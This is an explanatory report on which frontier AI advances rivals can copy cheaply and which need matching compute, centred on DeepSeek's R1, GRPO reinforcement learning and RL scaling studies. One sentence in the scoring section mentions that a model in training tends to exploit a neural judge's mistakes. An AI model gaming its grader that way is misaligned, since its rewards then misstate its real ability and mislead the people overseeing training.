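# Which frontier AI advances are cheap to copy and which need matching compute

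## What a rival needs in order to copy an AI advance

When one AI company's model does something new, other companies try to build models that can do it too. The time and money this takes vary enormously from one advance to the next.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips than OpenAI, released R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's existing model into R1 cost $294,000 at chip rental prices, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

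A published paper, however complete, doesn't help a rival match the size of a training run. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems, estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is about 150 times what DeepSeek used for the main training of the model underneath R1. That training took nearly two months on 2,048 chips, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than twenty years on the same chips.

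### How developers build a model

The work goes in stages, and each stage uses up different things.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model starts as billions of random numbers, its *parameters*. A program feeds it text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers track progress with a number called the loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

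The figures for R1's base model, from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), show the scale involved. The model has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about forty ordinary laptops. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, very roughly the length of 110 million novels. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, equivalent to one chip running for about three hundred years.

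The last unit, the *FLOP*, is a single arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, a pretraining run takes six FLOP per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need around 100,000 years to do the same computation.

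Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a grader (often an automatic check for mathematics or code) rewards the good attempts. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. It needs far less text than pretraining, but it needs problems, graders and a lot of compute to generate attempts.

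| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reasoning training for R1, from the same base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $10,000 figure is a little misleading. V3's post-training was so cheap partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on the outputs of its own earlier reasoning model, and the table doesn't include the cost of making that model. Cost figures for a single training stage often leave out earlier work that the stage relied on.

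Running the finished model also takes compute, called *inference compute*, which grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half to serve its products. A rival needs the compute for serving products only if it wants to win customers, rather than just show that it can match a result.

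### Measuring an idea in compute

A better method and a bigger training run can both raise a model's score, so it helps to measure them in the same unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, the estimated factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as a new technique does. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores as well with the technique as a model trained with 5×10²⁴ FLOP does without it, the gain is 5.

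"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates the gains from a range of techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A rival that already has the model needs very little compute to copy a technique like that.

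A training run's *effective compute* is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. If a new recipe is four times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 4×10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The multiplier is sometimes much bigger. The startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about fifty times fewer FLOP, using around half a million dollars of chip time.

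A more efficient method can therefore make up for much of a follower's missing hardware, but only while the leader lacks that method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if both adopt it and benefit equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

The size of a training run is therefore also a rather poor guide to who is ahead. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That ceiling is a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not only to more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Participants in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cautioned that the figure includes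 post-training and that, since it covers only "most" models, the strongest ones could have used more. The ceiling is also thirty times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, so runs that used less than outsiders assumed can still be large.

### What publication removes and what it leaves

Suppose a leader publishes everything it knows about an advance. What does a follower still have to pay for?

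It no longer has to pay for most of the search. This is a bigger saving than it sounds, because the final training run is a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The rest went on experiments, generated data and models that never came out. A follower that knows which branch succeeded can skip many of the others. Not all of them, though. For two Chinese developers that presumably learn a lot from the leaders, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, so they too spent most of the money on something other than final runs. (Three companies, with wide error bars. Denain and Wu don't lean on the differences, and nor should anyone else.)

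A complete and accurate publication also gives a rival the *recipe*, which includes the algorithms, the settings, the order of the steps and what went wrong. SemiAnalysis reports that a team at DeepSeek took several months to develop its method for shrinking the memory a model needs while it runs. The V3 report describes that method in about a page of equations.

Knowing the recipe for a model doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it. The clearest example is Marin, an open-model project at the research organisation Open Athena, which began pretraining a model of 535 billion parameters in August 2026, with 23 billion active per token and 18 trillion tokens of data. The architecture, the data and even the predicted loss are public (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). By the rule of thumb, the training run takes about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. A rival could copy every setting and, at DeepSeek's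 efficiency, would still need some two million chip-hours, or $4 million. Marin itself needed a gift of compute from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which calls the run the largest open and live one in history. Even so, it uses only about a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

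Data falls somewhere in between. Marin publishes its data. DeepSeek described how it prepared V3's 14.8 trillion tokens but did not release them, so a rival would have to build its own dataset from the description.

A rival also needs access to the hardware, which is a separate cost because a price of $2 per chip-hour assumes that someone will rent out thousands of linked chips at once. Microsoft pretrained its MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. A laboratory with 500 of the same chips could in principle do the same work in a little over three years, but the model would be out of date by then. Companies with much larger sites can repeat what was once a flagship training run as an experiment. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training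 runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data center could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, whereas the original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days.

Publishing a model's trained parameters helps a rival much more than publishing the knowledge of how to build it. DeepSeek made V3 an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download it and avoid the cost of pretraining, including the 14.8 trillion tokens and the training cluster. A follower could then start from the same place DeepSeek did and pay only for the last row of the table, plus the machines to run a 671-billion-parameter model, whose cost is not trivial.

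### What it is worth to know that something works

A leader can keep the whole recipe secret and still help its rivals, simply by announcing a result.

Knowing that a rival has succeeded can make an advance much cheaper to copy, even without any details of the method. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has ten ideas for giving a model a new ability. Each costs $5 million to test, at most one works, and the laboratory estimates a one-in-five chance that any of them does. If it tests them in turn and stops at a success, it will spend $45.5 million on average. Because it will fail four times out of five, that comes to nearly $230 million per success, and a sensible research director might well say no. If a rival then announces that it has succeeded, and its method is among the ten, the laboratory can expect to find it after five or six tests. That would cost $27.5 million on average, about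 an eighth of the earlier cost per success.

Once a team knows that an idea has worked elsewhere, it also reads its own failures differently. A string of bad results that would have been evidence of a dead end is now more likely due to a bug or a wrong setting, so the team keeps going.

Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect and gives an example from biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a major prediction contest in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew the general outline of the architecture but not the training details built a rival called RoseTTAFold. It came close to matching AlphaFold 2, averaging about 80% on one measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. The lag may have been even shorter for reasoning models. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report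 that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

None of this shortens the training run. In Epoch AI's example, a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

### Cheap compared with what

R1's price has caused confusion, mostly because people were counting different things. The extra training step that turned the base model into R1 cost $294,000, and including the base model brings the total for the official training runs to about $5.9 million. Neither figure covers the earlier research, such as DeepSeek's first trial of the reasoning method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, objecting to headlines about a "$6M" model, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well above $500 million on hardware over the company's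 history.

The first number applies to a developer that already has a good base model, and the second to one that has chips and know-how but no such model. The third is closer to what a new entrant starting from nothing would need. The leader's spending can also be counted in different ways. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, against an admittedly speculative 4×10²⁵ for o1. By that measure, the copy took a tenth of the compute of the original run. Its cost would look almost negligible next to the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

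Whether a rival has matched an advance also depends on which tasks are tested. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved performance by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, while probably adding less than 20% to training compute. The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science tests. Epoch found essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. The most uneven case in Davidson and colleagues' collection is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions. It had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Magic's fiftyfold saving also varies by task: it is 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

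To judge how easily an advance can be copied, we need to ask how much a follower must spend, on top of what it already has, to reach a particular score on a particular test, and how far behind the leader it will be when it gets there.

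## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the clearest cheap copy

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published the model's scores but not the details of its training method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's mathematics olympiad. OpenAI disclosed little more about the training than that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, needed little data, and taught the model to make good use of its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working on a problem.

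OpenAI also hid the chains of thought from users. One reason it gave was "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on the chains of thought.

DeepSeek already had much of what was missing. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use for R1. It released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1.

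| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (set after R1's training) | 80% | 75% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek quoted scores for R1 and o1 on 11 tests, and Epoch AI counted six wins for o1. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still a bit better overall, because developers choose which of their own scores to publish. R1 came closest to o1 in mathematics and contest programming and was furthest behind on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

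### Sampling, checking and scoring

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, without fine-tuning it on worked examples beforehand. DeepSeek's reasoning dataset had roughly 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and a program could check the answers to nearly all of them.

At each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, with random sampling so that the attempts differed. A program then marked all 512 answers, checking the final result against the known one for mathematics and running test cases for code. An answer also earned credit for keeping its reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find and exploit a judge's mistakes.

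The next step gives the algorithm its name, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The program compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. On an easier question with 12 right answers the figures swap round, to 0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. A success on the hard question therefore counts three times as much as a success on the easy one.

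Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the above-average answers more likely and every token in the below-average answers less likely. To keep training stable, it limits how much a single update can change a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, a carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less compute and memory.

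The formula also explains why the base model matters so much. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question except formatting. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16, compared with 81% for a model that solves it once in ten. DeepSeek's early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Training worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

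R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, on about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became frequent only after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning answers and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model on all of them and ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. These changes raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general-purpose answers, from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero's training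 was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the later stages made the model more readable and better at general tasks.

### The bill

Training R1 cost $294,000, which added about 5% to the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The later training for R1 took another 41,000 and the fine-tuning data 5,000, for a total of 147,000.

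Secondary reports have misstated these figures. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives 80 hours on 512 chips as the whole of R1's training, which would cost only $82,000. Others give 648 chips, probably from misreading the "64*8" in the paper, but only 512 chips fit the total.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that training R1 cost about $1 million, based on published details and guesses about the rest. It assumed 65,536 answers per step, when the true number was 512. That error would have put the estimate much further off, but Epoch AI also underestimated the cost of each answer, which partly offset it. On DeepSeek's figures, each of R1-Zero's answers cost about four cents, some twenty times what Epoch AI's assumptions imply. The answers may have been longer than the 4,000 tokens it assumed, and chips are often partly idle while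 a model writes one token at a time. Either way, counting arithmetic operations alone can badly understate the cost of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's figures leave out salaries, failed experiments, and the pay of human annotators who rewrote and checked some of the example reasoning. The failed experiments for R1 included two substantial lines of work. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. It also tried the kind of tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but text had too many possible continuations. DeepSeek published both failures, which spared labs that copied its work some of the cost.

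### Smaller copies

Other groups soon tried the same thing on smaller models, some using reinforcement learning as DeepSeek had. The Code-R1 project trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 12,000 programming problems for 832 steps, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). R1-V, a project for models that read images, advertised a cost of "less than $3" in its title. That sum can pay for a demonstration on a narrow task, but hardly for a rival to o1.

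Other groups skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a model on reasoning that another model had written. The best-known example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. *s1* also made the model think longer by appending the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%.

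DeepSeek's own experiments with Qwen models allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 47% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Qwen2-Math-7B | About 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 22% |

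Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a thousand examples taken from another model improved it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning did, although the two runs started from different versions of the model. Fine-tuning on R1's answers raised the same base model's score to 72.6%. These results make OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning look sensible.

DeepSeek admits that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. The 7-billion-parameter run helps address this concern, because its base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, came out in August 2024, before o1, and can't have learned from o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model had failed, but Qwen's was trained more heavily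 on mathematics, which plausibly explains the difference.

### What the training was worth

Epoch AI based its estimate that reasoning training was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to find how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's probable starting point. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Similar calculations on MATH, on a mock AIME and for Anthropic's Claude models gave ratios between 1 and 100.

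A tenfold increase in pretraining for V3 would have cost DeepSeek about $53 million at the same rental price. This figure is only an illustration, because Epoch AI couldn't make the calculation for DeepSeek's models. It had too few data points, and V3 had itself learned from an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model.

The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows for sure which base model each reasoning model was built on. The curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the true gain larger. Training accounts for only part of the gain. For Claude, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of it to longer thinking at the time of use, which made answers 10 to 20 times longer. A follower that copies the training still has to pay for the longer answers every time someone uses the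 model.

### Why so little training was enough

Guo and colleagues credit the base model, writing that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%.

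With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

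Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. The training seems to have made the models much more likely to use good reasoning that they could already produce. It also made them stop producing some rarer chains of reasoning that would have worked.

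Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that they performed similarly. With all six, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the score its base model could reach in 256 attempts. If that holds for larger models, a follower loses little by not knowing which algorithm the leader used.

Experiments with meaningless rewards provide stranger evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so most of that improvement must have come from something already in the model.

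Random rewards may have drawn out answers the Qwen model had already memorized. Given the first 60% of each test question, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama gained little or got worse under random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain vanished on the newer AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on fresh problems. It also found that the prompt format used at the start of training lowered the Qwen model's score, so part of the later improvement was recovery from that drop. The random-reward result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and a good reason to distrust cheap replications that report only Qwen's scores on old tests.

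Other evidence doesn't depend on random rewards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all 29 without that training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training.

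The training is still useful because a user with a hard problem usually can't check 256 answers to find the right one. Taking the most common answer doesn't help much. With 64 attempts per problem, it raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 reached 79.8% with a single attempt.

### Whether longer training adds ability

Several groups have since found cases in which reinforcement learning does more than bring out abilities the base model already has. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to base models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to settle the question, since some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to overtake the trained ones. *CurveRL* (2026) offers a tougher test, with up to 1,024 attempts. Its algorithm changes how much weight each problem gets, and the trained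 models beat their base models in 9 of 10 comparisons. Models trained with standard GRPO still fell behind the base model to varying degrees.

In the study of the 29 problems, short training runs mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, while longer ones also modestly improved its reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts training as adding new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets all of them wrong. Without that condition, a base model that runs out of space looks like one that can't solve the problem. By this standard, training rarely extended what a model could solve.

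Most of these experiments used models far smaller than R1, so they can't show how much of R1's ability was new. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model. Its developers think continued exploration can unlock deep reasoning that copying another model's answers can't. They also write that this kind of training can only build on knowledge from pretraining.

The disagreement affects how much compute copying takes. Drawing out an ability takes a short training run, and most of the value comes from a good base model. Adding new ability seems to take longer training or better algorithms, which can require much more compute.

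DeepSeek's copy was mostly of the first sort. For $294,000, it taught a strong base model, V3, to reason at length and reliably about problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI never published o1's method, so DeepSeek may have reached the same result by a different route. The low price depended on already having V3 and on quick, automatic marking. In software engineering, testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning, and R1 scored 49.2% on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, only modestly above V3's 42.0%.

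## When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much chip time as pretraining its base model. Six months after R1 came out, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as "at pretraining scale". As far as outsiders can tell, both used the same basic technique.

The early gains from reinforcement learning take little compute. A model often makes about 80% of its total accuracy gain in the first few steps, according to Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in a newsletter on AI training. The rest takes much longer, and each further attempt tends to use more compute and improve the model less.

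### What an attempt costs and what it teaches

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get a single grade at the end. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one *bit* of information, as much as a fair coin toss, however long the answer. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, so the model ended up writing about 18 times as much text for each grade.

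Agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps, generate far more text. Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that attempts in training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, while a 300,000-token attempt takes an hour and forty minutes, plus the time needed to run tools and tests.

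The final reward is also a poor guide to what went wrong. If an agent makes hundreds of sensible tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake hardly changes the reward. Cursor partly addresses this by inserting a hint at the point of the mistake and training the model to act as it would have with the hint. This gets more feedback from an attempt that Cursor has already paid to run.

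Marks also become less informative as the model improves. If it solves a problem half the time, each mark provides one bit of information. At a 90% success rate that falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% to 0.08. With DeepSeek's groups of 16 answers, a model with a 99% success rate gets all 16 right 85% of the time, and it learns nothing from those groups. Composer 2.5 began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor had to find and create harder ones during the run.

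Generating the attempts can take most of the chip time, even though generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. This is because chips run well below full speed when they generate one token at a time. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. If chips ran at 5% of peak speed while generating and 35% while training, generation would take 70% of the chip time.

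Poor scheduling makes this worse. If a group of chips starts eight questions and waits for the longest answer before starting the next eight, many of them sit idle. Interconnects reports that throughput rises more than fourfold when developers add new questions as old ones finish and update the model while it is still generating long answers.

### The curve and its ceiling

The largest public study of how these gains depend on compute is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and several universities. It used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, nearly three times as many as all of R1's reasoning training, which ran on older chips. Most of the experiments used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

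They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. B was about 2 for the best recipe, which means a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 90% by three times and 99% by ten times. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than twice the compute needed to reach 90%.

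The team fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours, and the curve's predictions closely matched the second half.

Some choices in the recipe changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss functions (the formula that turns rewards into updates) | Much higher ceiling |
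| Room for longer answers, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems per update | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger base model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing answers and updating the model at the same time | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling rewards | Mostly speed |

The larger model, a mixture of experts, beat the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush's separate work on Cursor's model, likewise reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. Some results that seem to come from skill at reinforcement learning therefore come from a good base model.

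The evidence on ceilings is more mixed than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, each reversal mainly affected speed and barely moved the ceiling. They still recommend keeping all the choices, because a precaution that is redundant on one model can matter on another. For example, higher-precision arithmetic made little difference to the final recipe on the small model but helped on the mixture-of-experts model.

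A bigger problem for a follower is that some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot. Yue and colleagues' finding that the choice of algorithm hardly matters may therefore hold only for short runs. A laboratory limited to short runs can still fit the curve and extrapolate, but the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, and many academic projects use less than that in total.

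The best recipe combined methods that other groups had already published, and anyone can now use it. Interconnects argues, however, that how to find the tricks that suit a particular model and dataset is still a well-kept secret, and that academics lack the compute to work it out for themselves. The study also relied mainly on one set of mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how far the ceiling would rise with harder problems.

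### What developers have disclosed

Developers tend to disclose these budgets as ratios, and they don't all use the same one.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and thinking time and still saw clear gains, but it gave no absolute figure (OpenAI, 2025). According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, post-training and more reinforcement learning compute drove its progress for 18 months.

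For Grok 4 (July 2025), xAI ran reinforcement learning on its cluster of 200,000 chips. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports more than ten times as much compute as before and a sixfold gain in efficiency from new infrastructure and algorithms. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, interprets "before" as Grok 3. xAI's phrase "pretraining scale" could just mean that reinforcement learning ran on the same cluster as pretraining, though a chart at the launch suggested that the two used similar amounts of compute.

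Post-training used about 0.2% of the chip-hours reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was over 266,000 chip-hours, or $530,000 at the same rental price, nearly double the cost of R1's reasoning training. DeepSeek also wrote that closed models were widening their lead over open ones on complex tasks, partly because open models had too little post-training compute.

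The highest ratios in the 2026 reports are Cursor's, and they come from secondary sources. Digital Applied, an agency that writes about AI products, reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own post-training. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute for post-training as Moonshot used to make the model.

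### Toby Ord's comparison

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was about to become a poor way to use compute. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots the model's AIME score against training compute, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing of the marks shows that both axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100.

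A 100-fold increase in thinking compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in training compute helped about half as much, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

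Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates had equated a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, with a 1,000-fold increase in thinking. By his conversion rate, the same step would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers had got good value from reinforcement learning so far only because they started with almost none. He thought perhaps one more tenfold increase would be cheap.

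He linked the shallow slope to how little information the model gets from each attempt. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

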